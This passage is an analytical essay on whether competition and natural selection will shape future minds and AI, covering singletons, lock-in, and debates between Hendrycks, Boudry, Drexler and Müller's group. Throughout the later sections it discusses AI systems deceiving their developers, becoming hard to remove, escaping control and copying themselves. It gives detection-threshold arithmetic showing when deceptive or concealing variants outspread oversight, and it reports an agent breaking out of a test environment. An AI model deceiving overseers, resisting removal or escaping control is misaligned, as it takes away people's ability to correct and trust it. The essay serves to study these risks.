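Accurate copying, deliberate design and patience bind only the lineages that adopt them. A singleton could set rules for every lineage at once, and Bostrom concluded in 2004 that if competition was leading somewhere terrible, nothing less would change its course. His argument has six steps:

1. Competition may favour minds that aren't conscious, or that never do anything for its own sake.
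2. If so, those minds will displace eudaemonic agents, or at least take most of the resources that eudaemonic agents could have used.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent such minds from appearing.
4. The remedy is therefore to change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents do well.
5. Any country or group that does this while it has rivals will lose ground to them.
6. Only a power without rivals can keep it up.

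Bostrom sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve the first step. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing good things because it has done so until now. He thinks the past is weak evidence for this. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers would live on one of the others and find a long history of progress.

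### Two ways to lose what people value

In Bostrom's first scenario, engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. An upload can then hire an arithmetic module for its accounts, a language module for its letters, and eventually an executive module to run its life according to its goals. More efficient rivals gradually replace uploads that prefer to do their own thinking, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables. The economy might eventually consist of modules and vast assemblies of modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, but he fears a rich and technically brilliant society with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

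The scenario would fail if mental abilities worked well only when tailored to one another, because minds of roughly human scope might then remain the most efficient unit. Bostrom accepts that this is possible, but he suspects that human-like minds are best only under the limits of human brains, whose parts nobody can copy separately or connect at high speed to parts of another brain. His scenario also requires the efficient assemblies to lack consciousness, and nobody yet knows which kinds of information processing are conscious.

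In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work. People enjoy jokes, music, friendship and sport partly because the tendencies behind them were useful to their ancestors, but those tendencies may not be useful in an economy of uploads.

Some apparently useless activities might survive as advertising. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a huge tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health, and a mind might similarly make music to show that it has resources to spare. Bostrom gives three reasons not to count on this. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. Minds might also prove their qualities using fewer resources, as people do when they show a lender their bank statements instead of an expensive watch. And some displays aren't worth having, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs of the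 American Northwest publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth.

The second reason is less convincing for abilities that an auditor can measure only by seeing them in use. A mind might still have to tell good jokes to prove that it can. But that would preserve only the activities that employers or allies wanted to test.

Bostrom also distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could lose a competition. They could lose their resources and die out, or keep what they have while their share of the total shrinks towards nothing. He doubts that they could protect their property forever against much stronger rivals. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the resources the others took could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who only wanted such lives to continue somewhere might accept that outcome.

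### Taxes that change fitness

Since learning and new combinations of modules would keep producing unwanted variants, Bostrom relies mainly on changing which variants succeed. He denies that this would mean helping the unfit, because a society's laws and customs already help determine who reproduces successfully, and therefore who is fit.

The policy need not eliminate every other kind of agent. Robots without feelings, for example, could create wealth for eudaemonic agents to use. Bostrom therefore thinks a ban on outsourcing mental work would be wasteful. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that the practice continues where it is most productive.

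Such a tax could be quite low. Suppose eudaemonic agents grow 10% more slowly than single-minded ones because they spend a tenth of their returns on things they enjoy. A government taxes the returns of the single-minded agents and gives the money to the eudaemonic ones, who reinvest all of it. The two groups grow equally fast when

tax rate = eudaemonic share of wealth × eudaemonic handicap

Keeping eudaemonic agents at half of all wealth requires a 5% tax on other agents' returns, and keeping them at a tenth requires a 1% tax.

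Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not be enough to preserve eudaemonic agents, even though people today enjoy themselves without a subsidy. Stronger agents might rob them, either openly or by influencing the law. Their values might also change, with more agents losing their eudaemonic character than gaining it. Finally, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. If a million people want it to survive, each can see that one contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

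### Why rivals could undo the policy

A country that protects its eudaemonic agents grows more slowly than one that has none. Selection then acts between countries, and Bostrom expects the protective ones to shrink in importance, disappear or abandon the policy. They might abandon it before they start to decline, because they foresee the decline.

How soon this happens depends on how much of a country's wealth is held by the eudaemonic agents it protects. The country's handicap is that share multiplied by the agents' own handicap. If theirs is 10%, the country's is 5% when they hold half of its wealth and 1% when they hold a tenth. By the earlier table of handicaps, a country with a 5% handicap would lose 99% of its relative size while a rival grew 10^40-fold, and one with a 1% handicap would lose only about 60%. Bostrom's conclusion is therefore much firmer for a society that wants most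 of its wealth to support good lives than for one that maintains a small reserve. Even the small reserve might not be safe if taxed agents could move abroad, or if a slight military disadvantage were enough to lose a war.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes similar pressure on today's firms and states as they adopt AI. It argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. If AI systems did most of the work and supplied most of the tax revenue, many more governments could be in that position.

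Competition would make the change hard to refuse. A firm that required human approval for every important decision would be slower than one that let AI systems decide, and a state that relied on human officials and soldiers could also fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues about competition between states, in which "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". If only some countries limited AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those whose citizens had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

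Firms rarely have offspring and inherit little from their predecessors, so competition among them may not look much like natural selection. But they can copy one another. If ten firms in an industry of 100 equally large ones stopped requiring human approval and grew 5% a year faster as a result, growth alone would take about 45 years to give them half of the industry. If a tenth of the remaining firms also imitated them each year, firms that don't require approval would have half in about six years. In Price's equation, imitation belongs to the transmission term, but these firms imitate because they expect to lose otherwise. Bostrom's countries abandon their policies early for the same reason.

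This process may not need fully autonomous AI to start. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient than people working alone, their output could come to dominate even where it fits human values less well.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that strengthens the trend but none that resists it, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. Jedlička cites the historian Roland, who compares technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect firms to use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, and they expect AI-equipped security forces to make protest harder.

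Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without serious conflict is unlikely. But opposition within one country doesn't remove the pressure from other countries. If a neighbour goes ahead and grows stronger, a country that held back may have to follow. Opposition could stop the process if it led countries to act together, or if countries that refused could defend themselves.

Bostrom allows one exception to his conclusion. In an open struggle for resources, eudaemonic agents wouldn't necessarily all be on the same side, and alliances would probably be mixed. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance by letting their allies inspect their motives and lock them in. A small group could then have a lot of bargaining power. If two coalitions each had 48% of all military strength, the uncommitted 4% could decide the war and demand permanent protection in return for its support.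 But if one coalition had 70%, it wouldn't need the small group's help. Bostrom adds that a victorious permanent alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and that people could more safely create one without fighting first.

### What would count as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom says that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that its inhabitants hardly notice. Advanced cultures might also form a singleton without any central authority if they all came to hold essentially the same values. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

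Another possibility is a moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose following the code lowers an agent's growth by 2%, but dealing with another follower raises it by 10%. If agents meet at random, followers grow faster than outsiders once they make up more than a fifth of the population. Below that level, selection works against the code, so its first supporters would have to deal mainly with one another or persuade many others to join. Above it, selection would spread and maintain the code as long as followers could recognise impostors.

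Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from small bands to states and international organisations. Better surveillance and lie detection could extend this trend, although wider use of cryptography might make central control harder.

### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi considers a wider range of remedies. What he calls an evolutionary future need not be bad. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win conflicts over territory. Stone Age people had no way to decide worldwide to remain foragers. Assadi describes three conditions that could let people choose their future, though none guarantees it.

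A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Countries might form one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest after its growth suddenly accelerated. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% after it began to industrialise. If a country that started with 15% grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world, its share would reach about 76%. But if several countries accelerated together, none might gain such a lead. Assadi also notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

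Strong coordination between independent powers could achieve the same thing. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. They enforced the system without an outside authority. Countries have also cooperated to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Rival powers find this harder when they can't trust each other's promises. Suppose two countries both think the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving the first 60% of the disputed land, but the extra land might make it strong enough to demand the rest. Assadi discusses deposits that a country would lose if it broke an agreement, and robots that both sides would build to enforce a treaty.

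Jointly built enforcers would be useful only if each side could be sure that the other hadn't sabotaged them. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads correctly but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could approve an object containing very little nuclear material. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this problem by reading one another's code. Assadi replies that such systems may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

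The third condition is a strong advantage for defenders. Farmers couldn't displace hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andamans, until they had ships that could reach the islands. If future technology protected a group just as well, the group could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. It might still have to compete hard until it reached that safety, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do.

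Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions were absent. Anyone who agrees can calculate a minimum probability:

chance of an evolutionary future ≥ chance of no world government × chance of no strong coordination, given no world government × chance of no strong defence, given neither of the others

He gives no numbers. If each condition has an independent 50% chance of being absent, the minimum is 12.5%. But the chances may not be independent. If failure to form a world government showed that countries were bad at cooperating, the chance of no strong coordination might be 80%, which would raise the minimum to 20%. To bring it below 1%, someone would have to be more than 99% sure that one condition is present, or about 80% sure that each is. These figures assume that people survive and keep control of AI. If there were a 20% chance that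 they didn't, the 12.5% would fall to 10%.

The calculation depends heavily on the claim that competition would decide the outcome if none of the three conditions held. If Christiano is right that patient agents can compete without giving up their aims, people might still get much of what they wanted. But the true probability could be much higher than the minimum, because a world government might use its power badly or fall apart. Assadi points out that even a government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

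### Whether a world order could last

A government with a 1% chance of collapsing each century has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. To control selection permanently, it would have to keep reducing that risk.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make a lasting world order possible. They assume AGI could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Past regimes fell because foreign powers invaded, leaders died, new technology changed people's values, or supporters rebelled. A world order run by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies on Earth, its officials wouldn't age, and its soldiers wouldn't mutiny. New technology would eventually stop disrupting it because nothing important would be left to invent.

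Such an order could preserve its founders' values by storing entire minds that understood them. Written laws can't anticipate every case, but a stored mind could consider new ones. Finnveden and colleagues suggest the following safeguards:

- The institution keeps copies of these minds in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
- For a difficult decision, it starts several fresh copies and gives them the facts in different orders. If they reach different conclusions, their judgment may depend on something that should be irrelevant.
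- Copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more, and the institution often resets officials to an earlier, well-tested state.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

Learning is the weakest point in the plan. Error correction can preserve a stored mind perfectly, but the mind has to learn about new circumstances before it can judge them. If its values are bound up with the rest of its knowledge, as they seem to be in humans, learning could change them. A very cautious institution could avoid troubling ideas, and in the extreme case stop all philosophical and technological progress, but society would then lose its best chance of discovering that its values are wrong. Finnveden and colleagues are especially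 confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be enough. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years, and see alien civilisations as the most likely threat.

They argue that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will create it. They also assume that people can build AI systems that reliably share the institution's goals. They think a dominant institution could probably do this because it would have no competitors and could use slow, expensive methods. A group still racing to become dominant would lack that advantage and might build disloyal AI systems first.

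Holden Karnofsky had earlier suggested that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he identified this claim as a weak point of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more detailed, but nobody has tested its methods on a real institution for even a few decades.

A world order might not need to be very durable at first. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for ten years and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period carried a 5% risk of losing power, the rulers would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 periods, or more than ten million years. If they also halved the risk with each new period, their chance of never losing power would be about 90%, and about half of the total risk would come in the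 first ten years.

MacAskill thinks agreements between countries could become equally durable. Two countries might build a treaty into all their military and police AI, if each could verify what the other's systems would do. If defence remained easier than attack, a balance of power might last without any treaty. But these arrangements would preserve the initial division of power, even if no one thought it fair.

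### Selection inside a singleton

A singleton has no competitors that could replace it, but its inhabitants could still differ, inherit traits and leave different numbers of successors. Bostrom recognises that the singleton would have to manage this population to prevent changes that might overturn its constitution.

A world order wouldn't have to catch every offender. If a banned type of mind doubles its numbers each month, inspectors can eliminate it by finding and deleting more than half of the copies each month. If they delete 60%, each copy leaves an average of 0.8 copies the next month, and the line dies out. But if a variant hides better and they find only 40%, each copy leaves an average of 1.2, and a single copy could have a million successors in a little over six years. Enforcement therefore selects for concealment, much as Hanson warned that uneven limits on copying would select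 for skill at avoiding them. The inspectors would have to improve faster than the offenders, or use one captured copy to trace its whole line.

Watching humans would be fairly cheap. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that computing power comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, constant supervision would cost about $88,000 a year per person, but if prices fell tenfold every decade, it would cost $88 a year after 30 years. Uploads would be harder to supervise, because their numbers can grow as fast as the supply of computers. Giving each upload an equally capable supervisor would take up half of all the hardware. A singleton could do this, although it would halve the population it could support, but a country with rivals could hardly spare that much hardware.

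Finnveden and colleagues think much lighter supervision might be enough. The institution would mainly have to prevent others from acquiring extremely destructive weapons or leaving for space that it didn't yet control. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay settlement until it knew how to give every settler a lasting desire to obey its basic laws and pass that desire on. The delay would have to apply to everyone, since a single group that left early could start a population beyond the singleton's reach.

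Selection could also affect the people or systems in charge. If officials rise by pleasing their superiors, those who are best at it will fill the highest offices, even if they govern poorly. Competition between countries normally limits how bad a government can get, because a badly run country falls behind. Assadi cites Hanson's worry that a world government would "rot" without this pressure. Resetting AI officials to an earlier state might prevent this decline, but only if whoever decided when to reset them remained honest.

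A singleton could go further and design its citizens to support it. MacAskill points out that such a dictatorship would hardly need surveillance, since nobody would want to rebel. Citizens would then differ little in loyalty, so selection would have little variation in it to act on. This might be the most complete way to control selection, but it would make a bad regime almost impossible to correct.

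Bostrom acknowledged this danger in both of his papers. When one country adopts a ruinous system, other countries can overtake it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be cruel or narcissistic. Even a benevolent system of taxes and subsidies would carry some risk. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on a state's payments lose much of their influence over it, and eudaemonic agents who survived on a singleton's subsidies would lose influence in the same way.

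Bostrom suggests, as one safeguard, that a good singleton maintain many different societies within its borders, so that people could compare them and learn from the more successful ones. The singleton would still have to stop the most aggressive societies from taking over the rest, and it would need some way to tell success through aggression from success worth copying.

Bostrom did not conclude that people should start building a singleton now, because doing so might reduce one danger while increasing another. Assadi thinks strengthening cooperation between countries may be more promising than promoting a world government, which could become a permanent tyranny. He also doubts how much deliberate effort could achieve, because the more history depends on competition, the less likely it is that anyone's decision to stop competing will succeed.

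## Whether today's AI systems evolve by natural selection

Nobody has the worldwide control over copying that Bostrom thought necessary, and companies and countries are already competing to build better AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would therefore shape AI systems and make them selfish. Critics reply that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and that breeding can produce unselfishness. In 2026 the dispute reached *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

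### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from two premises:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with examples from animals. A male lion that kills cubs fathered by a rival can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing spread faster than genes for kindness to all cubs. Selection can also produce cooperation, mainly when animals help relatives or partners that return the favour. He doubts that either kind of cooperation would make AI systems good to humans. Selfish people still need other people to achieve their goals, but AI systems might eventually not need anyone.

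He bases the second premise on Lewontin's conditions. AI agents can differ in their goals and their ability to plan, later agents resemble earlier ones, and some agents will spread more widely than others. The resemblance can come from imitation, without reproduction in the ordinary sense. For example, Microsoft gave up its browser Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Google's Chrome.

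Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its own agent only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's agent does better whenever it can profit from breaking the law undetected. Or suppose a firm uses two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. The firm is more likely to keep the second. Over time the surviving systems would be hard to remove, even if nobody intended it.

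Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. The systems that replaced such programs learn from data or practice, and they are far more capable but much harder to understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up some control to get better performance, but not that the systems themselves have become selfish.

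Hendrycks calls any behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent's intentions. He says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts systems that help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. An obedient system could be selfish in this sense, and so could a pocket calculator that put clerks out of work. This broad definition makes it easier to establish that natural selection favours selfish AI systems, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming. Hendrycks's fear that humanity will lose control also requires that deception and the pursuit of power help AI systems spread.

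### What users would select

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many. He suggested that a model should include people's tendency to copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, which should make AI evolve to please people, at least for a while. It should also include the incentives people can give AI systems, as employers do with workers. In the standard theory, an employer can get the best possible result from a worker who doesn't mind risk, while a worker who dislikes risk does somewhat too little. Cowen added that people might stop investing in AI systems if they did no work at all.

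Incentives of this kind work only on an agent that wants what the contract offers, which may not be true of AI. Cowen's point about pleasing people applies much more widely, and a very simple model shows what follows from it. Suppose a deceptive type of AI seems more useful than it is, so people make 25% more copies of it than of an honest type. In each generation they also discover some of the deceptive copies and delete them before anyone copies them again. Then

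relative fitness of the deceptive type = 1.25 × (1 − share discovered)

Deceptive copies spread only if people discover fewer than 20% of them. If people discover 30%, the deceptive copies have a relative fitness of 0.875 and dwindle. At 10%, their relative fitness is 1.125, and they grow from 1% of the population to a majority in 40 generations.

People choose what pleases them in both cases, so Cowen's assumption does not decide the outcome by itself. Hendrycks had already observed that a product can spread by only appearing useful. Developers reward AI systems for answers that people believe to be true, and these may be false when the system knows more than the people judging it. Cowen and Hendrycks therefore disagree largely about how often people can tell when an answer is false or a product only appears useful, and neither gives an estimate.

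### Breeding and running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that this reveals much about what the systems will be like. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, which places evolving populations on several scales, so that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit their traits from a few parents with only occasional errors, changes are mostly small, and success depends on an individual's own characteristics. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without varying. Empires are another because some outgrow others but few have anything like offspring.

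AI development differs from the clearest cases of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to people's ability to foresee some effects of a change and choose which systems to keep.

They think selection weakens as borrowing increases. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* draws a different conclusion from the same fact. Bacteria can copy genes for antibiotic resistance from quite different bacteria, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation, and an AI system might similarly find and add whatever code it needed to survive. Both points are correct. Borrowing makes an advantage less likely to stay within one lineage, but it lets a useful trait spread quickly through many. If the trait were a way to avoid deletion, how fast it spread would matter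 more than which lineage had it first.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. If it escapes and chooses its own mates, it has gone feral. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or prevented them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient as a result. This breeding meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection as fully as the evolution of lions does. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks used the broad meaning of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then used the record of selection in the wild to predict that AI will be selfish.

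This is their strongest point. Hendrycks, like Godfrey-Smith, thinks the difference between natural and artificial selection matters little to biological theory. That is true if the question is whether a population will change. But the difference is decisive for predicting which traits will spread, because a breeder can reward docility, which is rarely an advantage in the wild. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated systems may still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to fight.

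Competition might leave AI developers little choice about which traits to select, like a dog breeder who has to win races to stay in business. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, with help from regulation. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at the airline Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But air passengers are both the customers and the people at risk, so airlines have a strong reason to protect them. By contrast, a firm that buys an AI agent may profit from behaviour that harms somebody else. Boudry and Friederich add that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor because it has many uses and its workings are obscure.

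A capable AI system might also realise what its breeders wanted and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do this only if it were already selfish, so the pretence can't explain where its selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain the selfishness, deception would have to increase gradually over many generations without the developers ever noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it doesn't rule out systems becoming selfish in some other way, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim that it does.

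### What training selects for

Eric Drexler's work on nanotechnology led him to think that an evolvable replicator would be hard to build, and he later reached a similar view of AI. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) points out that an animal has to survive before it can pass anything on, so all its abilities evolved alongside a drive to stay alive. Training instead adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model makes fewer errors on some task. Researchers then keep the designs and training methods that gave good results. The system's own survival is not a measure of success at any stage.

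Training also differs from natural selection in that it uses a model's failures to adjust that same model, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing further to its species. Drexler adds that many AI products consist of several models that run for a brief task and then stop, so there may be no lasting individual to preserve.

He does not conclude that AI is safe. Language models learn from text written by people who want to live and gain power, and they can reproduce the patterns of those desires in the right context. He is more worried about systems that people select for being pleasing. Social media algorithms have already encouraged addiction and division by meeting the goals their designers set.

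Drexler is persuasive about training, but Hendrycks's example of the system that is hard to remove concerns a later stage, when firms decide which trained systems to keep using. A system can gain from being hard to remove even if survival played no part in its training. Drexler allows for this in a note listing economic pressure on AI and corporations among the conditions that could produce self-preserving behaviour. He thinks such behaviour results from particular conditions, which people can change, rather than from intelligence itself.

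### Evolution without a breeder

Experiments with self-copying programs show what can happen when nobody chooses the survivors. The biologist Thomas Ray built one of the best-known systems, Tierra, around 1990. He wrote its first program himself, using 80 instructions. As Ray (1995) explains, the program located its own beginning and end, reserved memory for a daughter program, copied itself there, and repeated the process indefinitely. According to Stanford University teaching material, random changes to single bits of memory created mutants, and when memory was full, a part of the system called the reaper deleted old or defective programs.

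Ray set no goal, but programs that copied themselves sooner left more descendants. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times as fast as the ancestor. In the time the ancestor took to double its numbers once, such a program could double almost six times, so its numbers relative to the ancestor's would grow about 30-fold.

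Parasites evolved that exploited neighbouring programs, followed by hosts that were immune to them and hyper-parasites that took energy from other programs. Ray also saw programs evolve that could reproduce only in cooperative groups, and then cheats that invaded those groups.

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993, gives researchers more influence over evolution than Tierra does. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that Avida's programs copy themselves, as Tierra's do, but can earn extra processor time by performing tasks such as adding two numbers. Programs with more processor time copy themselves faster, so researchers can steer evolution through the rewards they offer. In one standard design, each run began with 3,600 identical programs. Each program had 100 instructions, drawn from a set of 26, and each new program replaced a randomly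 chosen existing one.

*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* used that design to study populations whose mutation rates could evolve. When the route to better designs passed through worse ones, selection did not produce the mutation rates that would have been best in the long run. This supports Boudry and Friederich's distinction, because a breeder with foresight could have chosen a better rate.

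Another Avida experiment added parasites. A host could perform up to nine logical operations, each of which gave it access to a resource. A parasite that performed one of the same operations could infect the host and take some of its processor time. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* found that this conflict led to more complex traits. The researchers had decided which operations gave access to resources, but each program's success also depended on the other programs. AI agents that had to earn money to pay for their own computers would be in a similar position, because people would decide what to pay for but not how the agents competed.

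Tierra and Avida both begin with a program that someone wrote to copy itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were working instructions, so a typical program contained two or three instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated the two halves. Since the instructions could overwrite any part of the joint program, each half could alter itself or the other.

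Self-copying programs arose and took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, even though the system did not reward anything. They also arose when the researchers switched off random mutation. None appeared in SUBLEQ, a different programming language in which the shortest known self-copying programs are much longer.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed the result mainly to the way programs modified themselves and one another. Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, corrected this in *BFF*. They built a detector that recognised a self-copying program as soon as it appeared, rather than only after it had taken over. The soup produced its first self-copying program after about five million programs on average. Finding one by drawing completely random strings took 29 million, but drawing strings in which about half of the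 bytes were working instructions took only 450,000. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find self-copying programs, but it mattered because it let them spread. When the researchers blocked the copying of newly combined pieces of code, self-copying programs still appeared but did not take over.

An AI system that can copy itself still can't spread unless it gains access to another computer. In the soup, every program could write over its neighbours, and nobody removed the ones that did. These experiments are strong evidence that selection works on software and that cheating can evolve without anyone intending it, but much weaker evidence about systems whose owners watch them and can delete them.

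### Whether breeders would keep control

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution might soon emerge. Their breeder and ecosystem scenarios closely match Boudry and Friederich's domestication and ferality, but Müller and his colleagues doubt that breeders would stay in control.

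Their main reason is that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive or evade them, whereas breeding cows for more milk does not make them better at escaping. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that a system does not need high intelligence to cause harm. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects, though it is far simpler than they are. A self-copying AI system could be dangerous merely by using resources that people need.

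Boudry replied in a commentary for *PNAS* and at greater length in an online essay. He observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that developers have selected chess programs for ability for decades. These programs now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability is different from a wish to escape. But a chess program only has to choose moves, whereas an agent that does office work has to understand people, write code and use other computers. All of these skills would help it escape if anything led it to try.

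Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and different users may select for popularity, the ability to evade filters, or usefulness in an attack. Boudry answers that domestication always worked this way, with thousands of farmers and dog owners making their own choices and producing many different breeds. He is probably right that varied breeders make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same harmful trait. But variety helps less if the danger comes from the worst system rather than the typical one, because a single careless or malicious breeder could release a system that keeps copying itself.

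Once a population is feral, imperfect attempts to remove it favour the variants that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or on purpose. But he expects a long arms race, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt down feral ones. He also points out that computer viruses have never caused a true catastrophe and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

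Boudry and Friederich themselves call most computer viruses marginal cases that copy without varying, which weakens the comparison with AI. Programmers write most of the viruses' improvements. Parasites have a reason for restraint because they need living hosts. Feral AI systems would have a similar reason, but only until machines could run power stations and repair computers without people. One of Boudry's readers offered a better reason for hope. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they inherited the traits that breeders chose. Feral AI might also begin with much of its former docility. How long that lasted would depend on the number of generations, and a program that copied itself daily would go through 3,650 in a decade.

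In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) emphasise that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day, it fails about ten times daily. Boudry responds in a later essay that breeders worked in similar ignorance until modern genetics. Boudry and Friederich had mentioned one result, potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Growers could stop planting them, but a faulty AI system that could copy itself might be much harder to withdraw.

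The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to reproduce with variation. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate text by people who deceive. A moth with misleading markings on its wings has no intentions either, but its genes spread when the markings work. Boudry sees no such benefit to a language model once it is in use, and notes that developers retrain models when they discover deception.

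Deception can lead to more copies of a model when developers mistake it for good work. If a misleading answer makes customers happy, the developer may keep the model and build the next one in the same way, whatever the model's motives. Deception that developers notice lowers the model's fitness.

Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", meaning an escape with worldwide effects. Boudry objected that the virus behind the COVID-19 pandemic came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues point out in reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without human help in tests. They accept that these abilities did not come from evolution, but argue that they make a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible. Their reply weakens Boudry's objection considerably,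 because a virus had no designer and needed millions of generations in the wild to become good at spreading, while developers can give an AI system many of the necessary skills in the course of trying to make it useful.

A reader of Boudry's later essay also mentioned a recent incident where an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is evidence that people can temporarily lose control of a system. For evolution to occur, the system would also have to leave varied successors that kept copying themselves.

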